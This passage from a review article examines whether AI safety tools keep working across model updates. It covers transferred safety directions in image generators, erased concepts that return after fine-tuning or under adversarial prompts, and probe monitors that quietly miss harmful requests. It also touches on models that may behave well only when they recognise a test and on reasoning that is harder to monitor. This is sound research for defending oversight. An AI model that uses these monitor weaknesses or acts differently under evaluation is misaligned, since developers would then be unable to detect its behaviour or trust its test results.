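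The equation also suggests that a SPEED edit could be partly reusable on a fine-tuned model with the same text encoder. Since $\Delta C_0 = 0$, adding $\Delta$ to any other matrix $W'$ doesn't change its outputs for the protected concepts: $(W' + \Delta)C_0 = W'C_0$. Whether the edit still erases the target depends on how far $W'$ has moved from $W$.

### Borrowing a safety direction from a language model

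In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) went beyond fine-tunes by transferring a safety direction from a language model to several image generators. They computed the direction in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, as a difference of means over 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a city sidewalk at night, and the unsafe prompt describes him as a bloodied corpse.

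The target generators were Flux1-Schnell, Flux1-Dev, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. The team fitted a map from the language model's final layer to the generator's text encoder, as others have done between language models. They used 27,000 harmless captions and passages from Wikipedia to fit it. They compared three types of map, which were a rotation, a ridge regression and a small nonlinear network.

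A map can stretch or shrink a direction arbitrarily, so Poppi and colleagues set its length separately. They centred the activations for the harmless texts and took the ratio of their median lengths in the two models:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{median length in target}}{\text{median length in source}}, \qquad v_t = \beta\,\|v_s\|\,\frac{T(v_s)}{\|T(v_s)\|}$$

Here $v_s$ is the source direction and $T$ is the map. If typical activations have a length of 50 in the source and 10 in the target, $\beta$ is 0.2, and a source direction of length 5 becomes a target direction of length 1. Without this rescaling, steering in Flux1-Schnell was weaker and less consistent.

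They then added a multiple of $v_t$ to every token in the text encoder's output and generated images for 4,703 risky prompts. An image counted as unsafe if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. The table shows the share of unsafe images, followed in brackets by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on harmless prompts. FID measures how far a set of images differs statistically from a reference set, so lower is better:

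| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% (29.2) | 28.6% (34.5) | 38.4% (31.5) | 30.4% (31.7) |
| Target's own | 8.5% (35.3) | 9.6% (43.5) | 16.3% (34.6) | 9.1% (42.1) |
| From Llama, ridge map | 11.0% (35.5) | 12.4% (42.4) | 17.1% (33.9) | 10.5% (42.2) |
| From Llama, rotation | 3.8% (34.4) | 3.5% (49.1) | 8.7% (43.1) | 0.2% (73.5) |
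| Random | 28.1% (31.8) | 29.9% (36.6) | 22.2% (42.1) | 17.1% (45.8) |
| Names of the unsafe categories | 14.9% (38.5) | 17.9% (33.0) | 40.7% (31.4) | 28.3% (31.5) |

With the ridge map, the transferred direction reduced unsafe images nearly as much as the target's own direction and lowered image quality about as much. The rotation reduced unsafe images further, but in Z-Image-Turbo it did so partly by ruining the images. FID more than doubled, and the similarity between images and harmless prompts fell from 0.319 to 0.249. The rotation also didn't always beat the target's own direction. On a second set of 1,000 prompts, it left 7.6% of Flux1-Schnell's images unsafe, compared with 4.0% for the target's own direction.

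The random direction, used as a control, did almost nothing in the Flux models, but in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo it removed over 40% of the unsafe images while noticeably lowering quality. Some of the ridge-mapped direction's benefit in those two models may therefore come from disrupting the prompt. It still beat the random direction on both safety and quality, so disruption can't explain all of the benefit.

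The transfer is narrower than the list of models suggests, because the team steered only the text encoder, not the network that draws the image. The encoders of Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo are language models from the Qwen family, and both Flux models use the same T5 encoder. The study therefore shows that a direction taken from one text model can be used in another to change the images, but not that language models and image networks represent harm in the same way.

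Steering the encoder is convenient, though, because it avoids the differences between image networks. It also worked in a video generator, Wan2.2, whose rate of unsafe output fell from about 75% to 7% as the steering strength went from −3 to 5. But a negative strength pushes towards unsafe content, so the reduction from the unmodified model is smaller than that.

### Does erasure outlast fine-tuning?

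Once a developer releases a model's weights, users fine-tune it. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether erasure survives fine-tuning. They erased nudity, Van Gogh's style and guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods. They then fine-tuned each edited model on an unrelated subject, a particular dog, and measured how often the erased concept came back.

The table gives the share of prompts that produced the concept before and after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a common way of teaching a generator a new subject. "Adversarial" prompts are ones that an algorithm has adjusted to get around the erasure:

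| Method | Nudity: ordinary | Nudity: adversarial | Van Gogh: ordinary | Van Gogh: adversarial | Gun: ordinary | Gun: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44 → 50% | 76 → 91% | 2 → 8% | 16 → 26% | 2 → 24% | 20 → 51% |
| UCE | 28 → 54% | 86 → 89% | 2 → 2% | 28 → 26% | 8 → 10% | 36 → 48% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52 → 83% | 94 → 95% | 32 → 40% | 82 → 82% | 26 → 30% | 64 → 70% |
| SPM | 44 → 58% | 92 → 94% | 42 → 50% | 90 → 90% | 22 → 24% | 60 → 68% |
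| Co-Erasing | 2 → 30% | 12 → 77% | 2 → 8% | 20 → 20% | 0 → 14% | 10 → 48% |
| ResAlign | 12 → 14% | 38 → 38% | 8 → 10% | 16 → 18% | 4 → 8% | 36 → 56% |
| SHACE | 2 → 6% | 14 → 26% | 0 → 4% | 10 → 20% | 0 → 6% | 10 → 16% |

A safety edit that works well at release may not survive later fine-tuning. Co-Erasing, which learns from images as well as text, was among the best at suppressing nudity at first but lost most of that advantage after fine-tuning. ResAlign, trained to withstand later fine-tuning, started out worse, but its results on nudity hardly changed. Van Gogh's style returned less than the other two concepts. Two other fine-tuning methods gave broadly similar results.

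Small differences in the table mean little. Most of the figures for guns and Van Gogh are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so a rise of two points may come from a single image. Some scores improved after fine-tuning, such as ESD's rate for guns on a second set of adversarial prompts, which fell from 47% to 24%. Without figures for the original model, the results don't show how much of its ability came back. SPM's high rates may partly reflect its settings, since Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling its strength for styles and training it longer for nudity.

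Li and colleagues' own method, SHACE, chooses where to erase a concept based on which attention heads barely change when users fine-tune a model. They found that fine-tuning a model after an erasure leaves these stable heads closer to their original behaviour than other heads. An erasure stored in them might therefore come undone, so SHACE freezes the 30 most stable cross-attention heads and makes its changes elsewhere.

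Freezing heads clearly helped the erasure survive fine-tuning, but which heads were frozen mattered less. With none frozen, the rate for guns on ordinary prompts rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning. It ended at 6% with the 30 most stable heads frozen, and at 4% with either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads frozen. On adversarial prompts, freezing the most stable heads did better, with a final rate of 16% compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. But most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10%, 34% and 28%. The choice of heads seems to affect how thorough the erasure is more than how long it lasts.

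SHACE also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, but Li and colleagues had to identify the stable heads again for each model. They acknowledge that SHACE, like other erasure methods that edit weights, cannot guarantee protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

### Removed, or only harder to reach?

The dog experiment is good evidence that many of these methods leave the concept in the model. The fine-tuning images showed a dog and no guns, so a model that draws guns again afterwards can't have learned that from them. Results from adversarial prompts support the same conclusion without any fine-tuning. The model edited with UCE produced nudity for 28% of ordinary prompts but 86% of adversarial ones, so it could still draw nudity even though ordinary prompts usually didn't produce it.

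For closed-form edits, the mathematics shows why. Take an edit that sends one text vector $c_1$ to the replacement $c_*$, with a small penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the change and no protected concepts. The solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{(Wc_* - Wc_1)\,c_1^{\top}}{\|c_1\|^2 + \lambda}$$

For another prompt with text vector $c$, the layer's output shifts by $\Delta c$, which is proportional to $c_1 \cdot c$. If all the vectors have length 1 and $\lambda$ is close to zero, a prompt with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to "Snoopy" gets only 40% of the shift. The weights that generate his image also haven't changed, so a description of a white cartoon beagle that avoids the name could still produce Snoopy.

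Adapters and steering vectors leave the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has those weights can run the model without the addition. The SPEED paper calls such external methods fragile in open-source settings for this reason. They suit a company that runs the model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

Low scores are harder to interpret. After the SHACE edit and before fine-tuning, 10% of adversarial prompts for guns still succeeded. SHACE may have removed most of the model's information about guns, or the attacks may have missed other ways of reaching it. Activation patching could help distinguish these cases. Researchers could give the edited model the text keys and values that the original model computes for "a gun" and see whether a gun appears. If it does, the rest of the network can still draw one. UCE and LocoEdit change only the key and value matrices,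 so for them this patch would restore the original model's image exactly.

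## What does partial transfer mean for reusing safety tools?

A developer that updates a model has to decide whether to keep, adjust or rebuild each of its safety tools. The decision depends on what the tool relies on in the old model, and on whether anyone would notice if the tool stopped working.

### A probe used as a monitor

A monitoring probe scores activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Reusing the probe on another model is sound only if the concept can still be read along the same direction, at the same layer and token position, and the scores stay on the same scale.

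Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of linear probe on chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and applied them to quantized and fine-tuned versions of the same models. A probe counted as badly degraded if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05. This happened in 1.9% of comparisons after quantization, 43% after LoRA fine-tuning, and 54% after QLoRA, which fine-tunes an already quantized model. The table gives medians over all the updates:

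| What the probe detects | AUROC on original model | Change in AUROC | Change in detection at 1% false alarms | Badly degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Unsafe requests, as opposed to safe ones that look unsafe | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

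The 2,520 comparisons come from only eight fine-tunes and seven quantized models, each tested with many probes, so the percentages are less certain than they look. The updated models usually still represented the concept. In a smaller check, Duan retrained probes on them and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

A probe can also fail when the inputs change, even when the model stays the same. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple linear probe trained on shorter prompts missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. A new release that accepts longer prompts could therefore break a monitor even if the model's activations were otherwise the same.

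These failures are easy to overlook because a missed request isn't flagged. Suppose a monitor flags 50 of every 100,000 requests, and 10 of those 50 are harmful. If it starts to miss 4 of the 10 harmful requests, it flags 46, which looks like ordinary variation.

A second classifier may not help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens all traffic and a stronger classifier checks only what the probe flags, so the stronger classifier never receives a request that the probe missed. Sending it a random sample of unflagged traffic would help a little, but in the example above only about one unflagged request in 25,000 is harmful. A developer would learn more from a prepared set of harmful requests.

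### A failure that AUROC hides

Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the alarm is set at 0.5. The probe then misses about one harmful request in 65,000.

After an update, the harmless scores are unchanged, but the harmful ones average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.156. (These numbers are invented, but the shift is about what Cao and colleagues found at the end of the chat template in fine-tunes with weakened refusal.) If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, then

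$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.53 - 0}{\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.156^2}}\right) \approx \Phi(2.69) \approx 0.996$$

$$\text{share missed} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.5 - 0.53}{0.156}\right) \approx \Phi(-0.19) \approx 0.42$$

The probe still ranks requests almost perfectly, but it misses 42% of the harmful ones because their average score is now barely above the alarm. Lowering the threshold recovers much of the loss, at the cost of more false alarms:

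| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Harmful requests missed before the update | Harmful requests missed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.002% | 0.002% | 42% |
| 0.37 | 0.1% | almost none | 15% |
| 0.28 | 1% | almost none | 5% |

A monitor that handles millions of requests needs a low false-alarm rate. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore consider ordinary AUROC unreliable and use a version that gives more weight to false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. This version would reveal the losses in the lower rows of the table, but not an outdated threshold, because it is calculated over many thresholds.

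Duan's criteria have the same gap. An AUROC that falls by 0.004 counts as stable, and measuring detection at a fixed false-alarm rate normally involves choosing a new threshold. Some probes that look stable in that study, including those on quantized models, could therefore still fail for a team that keeps its old threshold.

### Steering vectors

For a steering vector to keep working, the layers after the one where it is added have to respond to its direction as they did before, and typical activations have to stay about the same length. If activations become twice as long, the old vector shifts them only half as much relative to their length.

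Failure is usually easy to see, since the vector is supposed to change behaviour, but damage to unrelated abilities is harder to spot.

Failures may be hardest to notice when a steering vector is used to suppress evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses it as a motivating example. If the vector stopped working in a later version, the model might behave well only because it recognised the test, and testers would see the same good results they would get from a model that behaves well everywhere.

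Counting how often a model mentions being tested is only a partial check of its awareness of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may be less aware of tests, or it may just mention them less.

### Edits to chosen layers

An edit depends on the particular weights it changed and on the concept having no other route to the output. A fine-tuned descendant inherits the edit, but further training can undo it, as has happened with erased concepts in image generators. A separately trained model doesn't contain the edit, and copying the old weight change into it would usually be meaningless because the two models use different coordinates.

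Some failures are obvious, such as when the matrices have different shapes or the edited model produces meaningless images. A partial return of the concept is much harder to notice, because the edit was designed to block prompts that name the concept directly. Developers also have to test indirect and adversarial prompts, and repeat those tests after every fine-tune.

### Labelled feature dictionaries

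To reuse a labelled dictionary on a new model, a team needs each latent to still respond to the same kind of text. If the team steers with the latents, each latent also needs to have the same effect as before. A dictionary can reconstruct the new model's activations well without meeting either condition. A team can catch a wrong label by reading the texts that activate the latent in the new model, though checking tens of thousands of latents takes a lot of work.

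The more serious problem is a concept that only the new model has. An old dictionary has no label for it, so searching the labels will never find it. Comparing the two models directly can help. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls whether it refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. But in their synthetic experiments, all the crosscoders they tested learned concepts exclusive to one model later in training than shared ones, so a crosscoder trained too briefly could miss the features that make the new model different.

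### What to test on each new version

The most important test for a monitor is how well it detects, at the old threshold, harmful requests that weren't used to train the probe. If a probe catches all of 300 harmful requests, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of requests like them. Measuring false alarms takes far more data, since a rate of 0.05% produces only about five alarms in 10,000 harmless requests.

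The test set should include both attacks that worked in the past and new ones, since a new version may have new weaknesses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes checking that the company's safeguards still cover earlier jailbreaks and running a new round of attacks on the model.

Steering vectors, edits and any latents used for steering also need a causal test that compares their effects with those of a random change of the same size. A monitor can work without passing such a test because it only has to detect the concept. But if the model doesn't use the direction that the probe reads, a low probe score is weak evidence that the model isn't acting on the concept.

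Side effects need their own tests, on ordinary tasks and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When Kramár and colleagues set a threshold, they count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question less than half as much as a missed attack. These weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic, so a developer whose users change may have to revise them.

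Finally, the developer can compare the old tool with one rebuilt on the new model. If the old probe fails and the new one works, the concept has moved. If both fail, the concept may no longer be readable at that location, and searching other layers and tokens makes more sense than calibrating again. This comparison saves the least work of the four because it requires building a new tool.

### Rebuilding or reusing

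Rebuilding a probe for a new model often takes little enough work to be the default. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with only about 350,000 parameters on Beam-501B-A23B, a model from Reflection AI. Most of the effort went into the data, over a million labelled pieces of conversation. Those labels apply to the text, so they can be reused for another model. The team ran conversations, including some written by other models, through Beam to get its activations, and could do the same with Beam's successor.

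However, if a label describes what the model itself does, such as whether it is about to refuse, the team needs new answers from the new model. Long inputs also raise the cost of training, which was 22 times higher for Kramár and colleagues with prompts of up to a million tokens than with short ones.

Simple steering vectors also take little compute to derive again, and they may be all a team needs. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Large dictionaries are better candidates for reuse, because a transferred SAE can shorten training and a shared dictionary like SharedSAE can preserve some of the labels.

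Reuse also makes sense when a developer has many fine-tuned versions to monitor. Duan tested a repair that needs no labels, in which a learned map translates the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates for the frozen probe. The map repaired all 111 of the 216 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, requiring only that a repair recover half of the lost AUROC or raise it above 0.70, but the results were generally much better. For harmful requests, AUROC returned to 0.954–0.958, slightly above the original 0.951. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse.

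This repair requires activations from the old model, so a developer should save them before retiring the model. The repair hasn't been shown to restore the old alarm threshold, and it has been tested only on updates that kept the same architecture.

Duan also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, so those can be checked first. On an unfamiliar type of update, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual damage, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. On an unfamiliar language model, the advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64), so the predictor is more useful for a long list of fine-tunes than for a newly released model.

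Teams need access to the new model's activations or weights (white-box access) whether they rebuild a tool or reuse one. A company that uses a model only through its developer's interface normally has neither. It can still use a classifier that reads text, which works with any model but may be less accurate. In Alfano and colleagues' test, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and a text monitor built on another language model, Kimi K3, detected 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. However, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on data labelled the same way as the test set.

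### What developers do

Developers publish more about how they build activation monitors than about how they maintain them between releases. Their probes are generally specific to one model. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their work informed the monitors Google later deployed. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would work on other systems. If a new release has activation vectors of a different length, the developer has to retrain the probe or fit a map between the two models' activations.

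OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. When a classifier detects signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI added these classifiers to Sol and Terra, but not to Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three models. OpenAI says it matches its safeguards to each model's capabilities, so Luna's lack of classifiers probably reflects risk and cost more than any failure to transfer.

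Text classifiers are less closely tied to one model. Cunningham and colleagues compared a text classifier guarding Claude Opus 4 with an older pair guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, and judged that the difference between the guarded models hardly affected the comparison. Classifiers can still need retraining for other reasons. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic retrained one after revising its rules on which biology requests to allow.

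Monitoring a model's written reasoning isn't affected by coordinates changing between models, but it may not work as well on the next model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information.

Developers have also used model comparisons in their release process. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic used such comparisons to track how evaluation awareness emerged during training. Successive checkpoints are the easiest models to compare because they share coordinates. Comparing a new architecture with its predecessor is harder, and the published examples come from research on smaller open models.

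### Do the tools depend too much on transformers?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether it matters that their methods are designed for particular architectures. Some worry that the most powerful future systems may not be language models like today's. Part of what researchers learn would carry over, but perhaps not enough to make those systems safe.

One reply is that the first model will be the hardest to understand. Nobody knows how to write a conventional program that produces fluent English, and researchers still can't fully explain how GPT-2 does it. Once they understand one such system, a second should be much easier, especially if different architectures learn similar algorithms from the same data. Another reply is that safety may require only one well-understood model at a given level of capability, if there is a good enough case for using it instead of others.

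The evidence on methods favours the first reply. Causal tracing worked on Mamba, and researchers replaced LocoGen's prompt swap with activation patching when image generators moved to joint attention. But they had to adapt the methods, and details from the old architecture could mislead them, as with the off-by-one step in Mamba's copying mechanism.

Much of the work described as cross-architecture compares one transformer with another, so it can't settle the dispute. Under *Criterion E6*, finding a mechanism in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B counts as a strong test of generality, but both are transformers, as are all the models that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared. Comparisons with Mamba and hybrid models are more informative, though these are still language models trained on similar text.

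The argument for a single well-understood model is weaker in practice. Developers and customers keep fine-tuning their models, which often makes a probe unreliable, and competitors can choose a model that nobody understands. The argument is stronger for an organisation that can freeze one model's weights and use it for a narrow, high-stakes purpose.

Even if the methods can be adapted, a developer that switches to a new architecture may have no working activation tools for a while. It could rely on text monitors in the meantime or postpone the release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, so a delay of that length is possible for a leading company.
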